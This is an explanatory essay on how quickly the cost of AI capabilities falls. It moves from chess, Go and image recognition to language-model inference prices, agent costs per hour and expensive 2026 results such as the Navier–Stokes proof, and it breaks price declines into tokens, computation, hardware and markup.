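DeepMind published AlphaGo's method but not the program itself, and others rebuilt it. Facebook made ELF OpenGo, and the Chinese company Tencent made PhoenixGo, which *Learning to Play* (2026) lists as available with a trained network. Volunteers used their own graphics cards to train another version, Leela Zero.

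*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that ELF OpenGo reached a superhuman level and beat professional players. The program played these games in 2018 and needed only one V100, a data-centre GPU.

Training was still expensive. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, training ELF OpenGo took two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. KataGo, which Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Players who download a finished network don't have to pay for training, but cheaper training meant that a small team could now produce a superhuman network and give it away.

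The date when a single consumer graphics card could run superhuman Go is harder to establish, because no famous match marks it. Wu tested KataGo against ELF OpenGo on a single V100 at 9 seconds per move. A gaming card a third as fast would have needed 27 seconds for the same search, an acceptable time in a serious game. Superhuman Go therefore probably reached home computers in 2018 or 2019, two or three years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

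### Image recognition

The best-known test of image recognition is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which a program gets five guesses per photograph. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) reports that all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong 16.4% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the runner-up's. Its developers trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, so anyone with a good gaming computer could have run it from the beginning.

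*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) examined how much less computation later networks needed to reach the same accuracy as earlier ones. For inference, ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, and EfficientNet-b0 matched the more accurate ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half years. Better network design alone therefore cut the operations needed by factors of about 1.8 and 1.9 a year, respectively. Hernandez and Brown had very few data points for inference and described this part of their work as "shallow".

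Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The computation needed for inference fell at a similar average rate, but an individual network can be efficient to train and inefficient to run, or the reverse.

| Network | Year | Operations per image (billions) | Saving in training computation, compared with AlexNet |
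|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.77 | none |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 2.00 | 4.3-fold |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.14 | 21-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 0.39 | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet was much cheaper to train to AlexNet's accuracy because it needed to go through the training images 8 times, compared with 90 for AlexNet. But each image took more than twice as much computation, so it was more expensive to run. EfficientNet-b0 was the cheapest to train and still needed almost three times as many operations per image as ShuffleNet. (The 18-fold saving in inference comes from a smaller ShuffleNet than the one in the table.)

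Counting operations also overstates the practical saving, because a processor spends time moving data as well as doing arithmetic. *ShuffleNet* (2017) reports that its network ran about 13 times faster than AlexNet on a mobile device, while the operation count implied 18 times.

Hardware also improved. Hernandez and Brown use Moore's law, the long-running trend in the power of computer chips, to estimate an 11-fold gain over seven years, or a factor of about 1.4 a year. Combined with a factor of 1.8 a year from better networks, this suggests that the cost of labelling an image at AlexNet's level fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. That is slightly faster than the rate for chess and much slower than the rates for language models.

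There are also published prices for image recognition, from Stanford's *DAWNBench*, an open contest that accepted entries from late 2017 until March 2020. One of its measures was the cost of labelling 10,000 ImageNet photographs on a rented cloud computer, using a network whose five guesses included the right label at least 93% of the time. The table gives the cheapest entry for each month, from the full list on Stanford's *imagenet inference* page.

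| Date | Cost of 10,000 images | Network |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | $0.07 | ResNet-152 |
| April 2018 | $0.02 | ResNet-50 |
| December 2018 | $0.02 | ResNet-50 |
| June 2019 | $0.00 | ResNet-50 |
| October 2019 | $0.00 | ResNet-26d |

The zeros are costs of less than half a cent, rounded down, so the price fell at least 13-fold in the 19 months to June 2019, or at least 5-fold a year. That rate is within the range for language models.

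The price fell unevenly, as did the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. It dropped by about three-quarters in five months, then hardly changed for the next eight. By Yun and Gu's unrounded figures, Alibaba Cloud's winning entry of December 2018 was only 6% cheaper than the previous best.

The early drop in cost was also partly due to a starting point that was easy to improve on. Stanford supplied the first entries, using a network with 152 layers. Competitors found that 50 layers were enough, and later 26. They also tuned their networks to just pass the threshold, and the October 2019 entry scored 93.03%. Alibaba Cloud cut the cost further by storing each of the network's numbers in 8 bits, which speeds up the arithmetic but makes the network slightly less accurate.

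In one pair of entries, Alibaba Cloud roughly halved the cost through software alone, reducing the time per image from 4.2 milliseconds to 2.3 on the same type of rented machine. The list dates the faster entry to May 2018, seven months before the slower one, but the faster entry used a newer version of TensorFlow, so the date is probably a mistake. The table omits the faster entry for that reason.

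The task was already cheap in the first month of the contest, when a dollar was enough to label more than 140,000 photographs. A phone can now do it easily. *Profile Job Results* (2025), a test by the phone chip maker Qualcomm, reports that a later version of ShuffleNet took 323 microseconds per image on a Samsung Galaxy S23. At that speed, the phone could label 10,000 photographs in just over three seconds.

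### From first demonstration to consumer hardware

| Capability | First demonstration | Consumer hardware | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess at Kasparov's level | 1997, special-purpose machine | Home computer, 2005 or 2006 | 8 to 9 years |
| Chess at Kasparov's level | 1997, special-purpose machine | Phone, 2009 | 12 years |
| Go above the best professionals | 2016, 48 TPUs | One gaming card, about 2018 or 2019 | 2 to 3 years |
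| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012, two gaming cards | Gaming computer, 2012 | None |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012, two gaming cards | Mobile device, 2017 at the latest | 5 years or less |

Much of the variation comes from how expensive the first system was. IBM built a specialized machine to win one match, while AlexNet's developers used graphics cards that anyone could buy. Three cases are too few to show that the interval is getting shorter, even though Go took much less time than chess.

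The rate of decline determines how long a capability stays expensive. Suppose a capability first appears at a thousand times the price that an ordinary user would pay. If the cost halves every year, as it did for chess between 2013 and 2021, it takes ten years to fall to that price. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for language models, it takes between three years and four years and four months. Falling costs are an old pattern in AI, but anyone who plans around the history of chess will probably have far less time than they expect with language models.

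Weak commercial pressure may explain part of the difference. Few companies stood to make money from cheaper chess or Go moves, and volunteers did much of the work. In DAWNBench, where cloud companies competed for a public ranking, the price fell about as fast as it has for language models. That contest was short and its first entry was inefficient, so it is only weak evidence that competition makes prices fall faster.

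These tasks are narrow, which could make their costs easier to reduce than those of a more general system. A chess engine only has to play chess, so its developers can remove everything that doesn't help it win. Developers can remove less from a language model that must handle law, programming and medicine. Even within a single game, a cheap system with an excellent record can have weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. They beat it, even though it is superhuman against ordinary opponents.

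The tasks that have a record are also a biased sample. Hernandez and Brown note that every task they measured had attracted heavy investment and had seen large, widely recognised progress. They suspected that similar tasks would show similar gains, but thought the same techniques might do little for other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning.

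## How expensive and slow a capability is when it first appears

The cost of running a capability when it first appears varies widely. Playing chess at Kasparov's level took a purpose-built machine, Deep Blue, while AlexNet ran on two gaming cards from the start. The cost varies just as much among language models. In September 2026, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a single mathematical proof, but GPT-5.2 could do well-specified office work for less than 1% of an expert's fee on the day it came out. A developer can reach a new level of performance by spending more on each task or by training a better model, and the starting price depends largely on which method gets there first.

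### What extra spending buys

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it published a chart of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the computation used. The score climbs steadily, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the cost. Toby Ord's reading of the chart, which Epoch AI repeats, is that 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, so this is a rough reading. It fits the equation

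score = a + b × log10(spending)

with b equal to 30 percentage points. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 30 points, and every extra 10 points slightly more than doubles the cost. If a later model has a value of a that is 30 points higher, it reaches the same score for a tenth of the money. A developer who wants the score before that model exists can have it at ten times the price.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, cites the early programming system AlphaCode as an extreme case. AlphaCode solved almost nothing with one attempt per problem. It solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts at each and over 30% with a million, so roughly doubling the score took a thousand times as many attempts.

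More training can substitute for more spending per task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much inference to get the same result. If the same ratio holds in the other direction, ten times more training would cut the cost of a task about 25-fold on the day the new model comes out. The capability could then stop being expensive as soon as the developer finishes training the next model.

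Extra spending doesn't help in every case, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
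| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising because their limits were already generous. On HealthBench, however, 625 times more tokens barely improved results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, but a model giving medical advice has no such check.

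The gains on the first two benchmarks are uncertain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which no one could do for a question that hasn't been answered yet. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

Some capabilities have no expensive early version, because spending more on a weaker model does not always match the results of a better one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks, but this gain was less consistent. METR likewise notes that new models tend to reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

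### The rising cost of setting a record

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They tracked the price of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks. Their sample has only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two, so a single expensive model can change the trend a great deal.

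They also tested how much of the progress in scores came from higher spending. They first fitted a trend in scores over time, and then fitted it again with the price of each run included:

logit(score) = a + b × time + c × log(price)

If b shrinks when the equation includes price, part of the apparent progress came from paying more. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, b fell from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the improvement went along with higher spending. The drop was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified (from 1.10 to 0.89) and on the mock AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2). On the AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run could match the score of a $1 model from about three months earlier.

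Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, training in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. They say this training doesn't directly raise the cost of inference. Ord thinks it raises the cost indirectly, because it works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. The AIME results fit Gundlach and colleagues' view better, but they cover less than two years.

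The cost of running a benchmark can rise quickly and still be low per task. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark has about 500 software bugs, so the cost per bug is a few dollars or perhaps tens of dollars. Whether that is expensive depends on what a programmer would charge to fix the same bug.

### What an agent costs per hour of human work

METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task as long as its time horizon by the number of hours in that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour time horizon and a two-hour task costs $20 to run, it costs $10 for each hour the person would have needed.

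For this, Ord used a chart that METR had published with its tests of GPT-5, showing how each model's time horizon grows with spending. At first, a little more money lengthens the horizon a lot, and the hourly cost falls. Later the curve flattens and the hourly cost rises. Ord could not use METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps running a model well after it stops improving.

At their cheapest points, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Since an agent fails half of the tasks at its horizon, each success would cost even more.

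Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, agents would be too expensive for practical use when they first manage tasks of a given length. He acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models and that he did not plot their costs against their release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so their true costs could be several times lower.

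A critic of Ord's method used METR's records of individual attempts and reached the opposite conclusion. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches under a limit on the cost of each task. The limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model can solve, because successes on those tasks raise the horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore assigns a task of an hour or two the cost of a much longer one. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it solved a task of one to two hours, but it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

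The critic compared the actual cost of successful attempts near each model's time horizon with the cost of human labour. The AI cost was about 3% of the human cost for current models, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Even limiting the AI's spending to 1/32 of the human cost made little difference to the trend, with time horizons still doubling about every three months.

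Counting only successes makes the AI look cheaper, since agents are more likely to succeed on tasks that need little work. Including failures raised the ratio of AI cost to human cost for some reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, but produced no upward trend. The costs are estimates, because METR's records list total tokens without separating input from output. But the estimates would have to be about 30 times too low for the typical successful attempt to cost as much as paying a person to do the task.

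The reply is more convincing on whether ordinary agent work is becoming more expensive relative to human work, because it uses recorded attempts and more recent models. Ord's figures are closer to what someone must be prepared to spend to get the most out of a model, and that amount matters more for a first demonstration.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best current models could do cybersecurity tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when they had 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger allowance. These results need not contradict the finding about spending limits, because AISI's limit is the same for every task, so the longest tasks run out of tokens first. A limit of 1/32 of the human cost rises with the length of the task, so it is eight times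 higher for an eight-hour task than for a one-hour task.

AISI's larger limit of 50 million tokens isn't necessarily expensive either. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that many tokens would cost $400 if all were input and $2,000 if all were output, before any discount for rereading. A human at Ord's rate of $120 an hour would charge $1,680 for 14 hours. Agents read much more than they write, so the agent would probably be cheaper than the human even if it used every token.

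The longer trend in hourly cost depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the task. If it grows in proportion, the hourly cost stays level. AISI says the growth is roughly proportional, but its round figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. In those figures, tokens grow faster than time, which would support Ord for very long tasks. However, tasks vary widely, and AISI has studied only cybersecurity and software.

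In a separate study, METR (2026) tested whether agents could keep improving a result if given more money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It gave agents about $10,000 per run. Agents using GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, and the best agent, which used Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5%. METR estimated that people would have achieved about 4% for the same money.

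At budgets of up to about $3,000, the best agents were better value than people, but spending more improved their results little. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have made this work much cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models, including Opus 5, so the $3,000 limit may already have changed.

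### The cost of the hardest results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds under them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens.

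According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for $6.5 million of that. The true figure could be quite different, because OpenAI used a more capable internal model whose running cost is unknown and the calculation leaves out input tokens. If OpenAI did not know in advance which problem its agents would solve, the cost of getting the solution also includes what it spent on the others.

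One of the other problems was far cheaper to solve. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 hours of agent time, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If those agents wrote at the same speed and price per token, the Euler result cost around $37,000. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, which may have reduced the cost of solving that problem.

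Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. A second result, on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, cost about the same and took a billion output tokens.

| Result | Agents | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | $6.5 million at public token prices |
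| Euler | nearly 100 | 50 hours | $37,000, if speed and token price were the same |
| HAWK | several | 60 hours | $100,000 |
| Weakened cipher | not stated | about a week | $100,000 |

These sums are large for a single task but not for the amount of work involved. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $100,000 pays for about four months of one expert's time, and HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. The Navier–Stokes proof cost more than most universities could spend on one problem, but many mathematicians had worked on that problem for decades without success.

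Once a proof is published, nobody has to pay to discover it again, so a falling price matters for the next discovery of similar difficulty. Roodman estimates that the price of benchmark tasks falls by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a problem as demanding as Navier–Stokes would cost about $500,000 after one year and $38,000 after two. It is not known whether the price of discoveries falls that fast.

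### Speed and the number of copies

A new capability can be slow because each agent writes slowly or because the task requires a lot of writing. OpenAI's figures for Navier–Stokes suggest the second explanation. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or around 30 words, which is far faster than a person can type. At that speed, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to write all 130 billion tokens.

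OpenAI got the proof in under four days by running many agents at once. This works better when agents can try different ideas independently than when each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Using several attempts helped most on benchmarks that only require an answer to a question, and least where the agent had to build on earlier work in the same computer environment.

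The number of copies that can run at once depends on the available chips. If the chips can produce R tokens a second in total and each copy writes r tokens a second, then

number of copies = R / r

For Navier–Stokes, R was about 410,000 tokens a second. At the same total rate, OpenAI could instead have run 20,000 agents at half the speed or 5,000 at twice the speed.

In practice, the total cost changes with the speed. A chip works most efficiently when it handles many users' requests together, because it can load the model's parameters once for all of them. Each user waits longer, but the chip produces more tokens overall. To answer faster, a provider has to handle fewer requests at a time, which makes each token more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider for each model, so their prices are for customers who can wait. Someone who needs a new capability urgently may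 pay more than their price curves show.

Cheaper inference can also mean more copies of an AI agent. If a developer finds a way to use a tenth of the computation per token, chips that ran 10,000 agents can run 100,000 at the same speed. If the price falls only because the provider accepts a smaller profit, the same chips can still run only 10,000. The reason for a price drop therefore matters when predicting how widely people could use a capability.

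Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Claude improved the attack on the weakened cipher in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for another 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could verify. When a computer can check the result, even a very difficult task may take only a few days.

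### Which capabilities start out expensive

A capability is most likely to start out expensive when a developer can achieve it by running more attempts and can recognise a success, as with writing proofs and programs or finding security flaws. Very long tasks are also likely to start out expensive because they take so many tokens. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens, and a recent model used up to a billion on one test of rebuilding existing software.

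Shorter tasks more often become possible when a new model is released, at that model's ordinary price. The Decoder reports that Anthropic claims Opus 5 scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on a test called Frontier-Bench, at a lower cost per task. Medical conversation probably improves this way too, since spending more on an existing model hardly raises its HealthBench score.

The same capability can look expensive or cheap at first, depending on whether anyone paid for enough tokens to find it early. AISI knows that current models can do 14-hour cybersecurity tasks because it allowed them 50 million tokens. If it had kept its limit at 2.5 million, it would have found this capability only when a later model could do the tasks with one-twentieth as many tokens, and the capability would have seemed cheap from the start.

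## Why the cost falls, and how algorithmic gains shorten the expensive period

If a new model can do a 14-hour cybersecurity task with a twentieth of the tokens, the task costs a twentieth as much, provided nothing else changes. The number of tokens is one of four factors that make up the price:

price per task = tokens per task × computation per token × price of computation × seller's markup

Computation here means arithmetic operations, and the markup is the seller's price divided by the seller's cost. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model performs 80 billion operations for each token. The seller rents a chip for $3 an hour that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second. The chip finishes 45 tasks an hour, so each task costs the seller about 6.7 cents. With a markup of 1.5, the user pays 10 cents.

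The factors multiply, so halving two of them cuts the price to a quarter, and a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), from Microsoft, predicts that the price per token at a given level of intelligence will keep falling, but notes that reasoning models and long-running agents occupy chips for longer.

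### Fewer tokens per task

Reasoning models use many of their tokens on intermediate reasoning that the user may never read. A developer can shorten this reasoning during reinforcement learning by rewarding correct answers more when they take fewer tokens. Better models also make fewer false starts, so an agent repeats fewer steps.

Savings from shortening a model's reasoning are limited, because the model still has to write the answer. If a model uses 40,000 tokens of reasoning to write a 2,000-token program, removing all the reasoning cuts the output 21-fold, from 42,000 tokens to 2,000. Reducing the output further would require a shorter program.

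### Less computation per token

The computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, which are the parameters the model uses to produce that token. Each one accounts for about two operations, so a model with 40 billion active parameters performs about 80 billion operations per token. In an earlier version of *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important influence on the price of running a model.

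Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, which gets similar quality from fewer parameters. The small model often learns from the probability the large model gave to each possible next token, as well as from the text the large model wrote. Those probabilities carry more information than a single correct token, so the small model learns more from each example. Training a small model on better data, or for much longer than usual, has a similar effect.

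A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for any one token, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need almost 19 times as many operations per token. But the provider still has to keep all the experts in memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of more than nine Nvidia H100 chips.

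Long texts are also expensive to process because a standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the others. In one version, the number of comparisons for a text of n tokens grows with n√n instead of n², a thousandfold reduction for a text of a million tokens. On shorter texts, the lower price may not make up for the loss in quality.

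Caching stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. Providers can also keep these results between requests, which is why they charge less for text the model has already read. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to a history that it rereads at every step. It reads 2.55 million tokens in all, of which only 100,000 are new. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal rate, as Gundlach and colleagues found to be typical, caching cuts the cost of reading to about a seventh.

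### More work from each chip

A chip often spends more time fetching a model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic with them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes a second and its top speed as about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 60 billion bytes. Reading all the parameters once takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip would spend almost all its time reading memory, so providers process many requests together.

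Lower-precision arithmetic, which Alibaba Cloud used to label images cheaply, stores each parameter in fewer bits, with a small loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 15 billion bytes, and the chip can read it in 4.5 milliseconds. Newer chips also do low-precision arithmetic faster.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes four guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

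1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

When a is 0.8, this comes to about 3.4 tokens for each reading of the large model, compared with one in ordinary decoding. Done properly, the method doesn't lower output quality, but it uses more arithmetic, so it helps less when a chip is already busy with many users.

These techniques lower the price of computation in the formula because the same chip does more useful work per hour. Gundlach and colleagues still count them as algorithmic progress, since the techniques don't require better chips.

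### Cheaper chips and competing sellers

*To Store or To Regenerate* (2026) fitted a trend to the prices of data-centre chips. The price of a given amount of 16-bit computing power fell by 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. Measured at the lowest precision each chip supports, the price fell by 41% a year, or a factor of 1.69.

Individual comparisons can suggest much larger gains. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Nvidia reports that one of its newer systems, which fills a rack, produces about 30 times as many tokens as an equivalent system of the previous generation. The figure is Nvidia's own and doesn't account for the difference in price between the two systems.

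The price of computation also depends on the seller. *AquiLLM* (2026) found that in September 2026, renting an H100 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies and $7 to $11 from the largest providers.

AI companies rarely cut the prices of their existing models, even when they face competition. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, but the posted prices of existing models fell by only 14% a year on average. With more weight given to heavily used models, the average posted price rose by about 11% a year, partly because two developers had raised low introductory prices.

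Prices therefore fall mainly because new models offer more for the money, so a customer who never switches models gets little of the benefit. Customers who did switch spent much of the saving on better models, so the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year.

### How much each cause contributes

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models, which they treat as close to cost, so any fall should come from better algorithms or cheaper hardware. On GPQA Diamond, these prices fell 4.6-fold a year. They assumed that hardware prices were falling by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, which leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year from better algorithms (4.6 ÷ 1.43).

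They attributed the faster fall in closed-model prices to competition. The table approximates the effect of competition by dividing the factor for all models by the factor for open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates of algorithmic progress, and the researchers' overall estimate is a factor of about 3 per year. The similarity may be partly luck, because the 90% confidence intervals are wide, running from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for the AIME. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the GPQA figure half the weight in its estimate and gives the other half to three studies of training efficiency. Its combined estimate is a factor of 2.5 per year, with a range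 of 1.5 to 7.5.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. The figure of 3 comes from the best-value open-weight models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the assumed improvement in hardware. Taken literally, this would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as faster responses. This is reasonable, but it means that the figure of 3 describes the best developers and can't be applied to the whole field.

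The earlier version of the study also shows how much the method matters. Gundlach and colleagues grouped open-weight models by their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning and followed the lowest price per token in each group. These prices fell by a factor of about 12 a year on average. When they fitted a single equation to all the models, they got a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Both methods used the prices providers charged in mid-2025, even for older models, so better hardware should explain little of either result.

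A reader of that version questioned whether the lowest open-weight price is close to cost. The researchers agreed that many providers set their prices with fast service in mind, but hoped that choosing the cheapest provider would reduce the problem.

The hardware step is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 30% yearly fall in price, but the source they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would be a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond only from 3.2 to 3.5. *To Store or To Regenerate* supports the 30% fall in price.

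The competition factor is probably the least reliable of the three. If closed developers found better techniques for mathematics and kept them secret, their prices would fall faster than open-weight prices without any change in markup. Some of the competition factor of 2.5 for the AIME could therefore be algorithmic progress. The OpenRouter results make this more plausible, since new models bring better technology and lower prices at the same time.

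### Cheaper to train, or cheaper to run

Developers can also find ways to train a model with less computation, so more organisations can afford to build a model of a given level. Running a model more efficiently reduces the cost of each use.

The best-known estimates of training efficiency suggest that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. These estimates cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

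An analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 found a much faster rate for catching up, or reaching a level that another model has already reached. For each of several capability scores, the analysis fitted a trend to the models that had reached the score with less training computation than any before them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

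Later developers have advantages that could explain the faster rate. They know the result is possible, they may know roughly how the first developer did it, and they can train on the outputs of existing models. The analysis also includes improvements made after pretraining, which the older estimates leave out.

A critic objected that the results for individual scores were too scattered to trust, ranging from a factor of 2 to almost 30,000. The critic also argued that starting from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, made later progress look faster, because their developers had used unusually large amounts of computation. The author removed both models and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection about them. Other objections still stand. Newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and the analysis leaves out many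 closed models because outsiders don't know how much computation went into them.

The most important objection is that reasoning models can get a high score with less training by using more computation each time they run. The analysis gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which used about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. But running a standard set of tests cost about $38 on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one, because the newer model generated about seven times as many tokens and each token cost more. A 20-fold fall in training cost therefore can't be used as the annual factor by which the price of a task falls.

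Even the critic thought 3-fold was too low for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year at one level of capability. If that is roughly right, many more developers can soon afford to build a model that matches last year's best, and the added competition can lower prices. A developer can also use the saved computation to train a smaller model for longer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

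### Why some innovations help only at large scale

Some techniques save much more computation in large models than in small ones, where they save almost none. Suppose an old training method needs 8 times as much computation each time it halves a model's errors, while a new one needs only 4 times as much. If both methods start out needing the same amount of computation, the new one is twice as efficient after one halving and 32 times as efficient after five. The saving grows with the size of the project, even without further inventions.

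Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than half. The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments.

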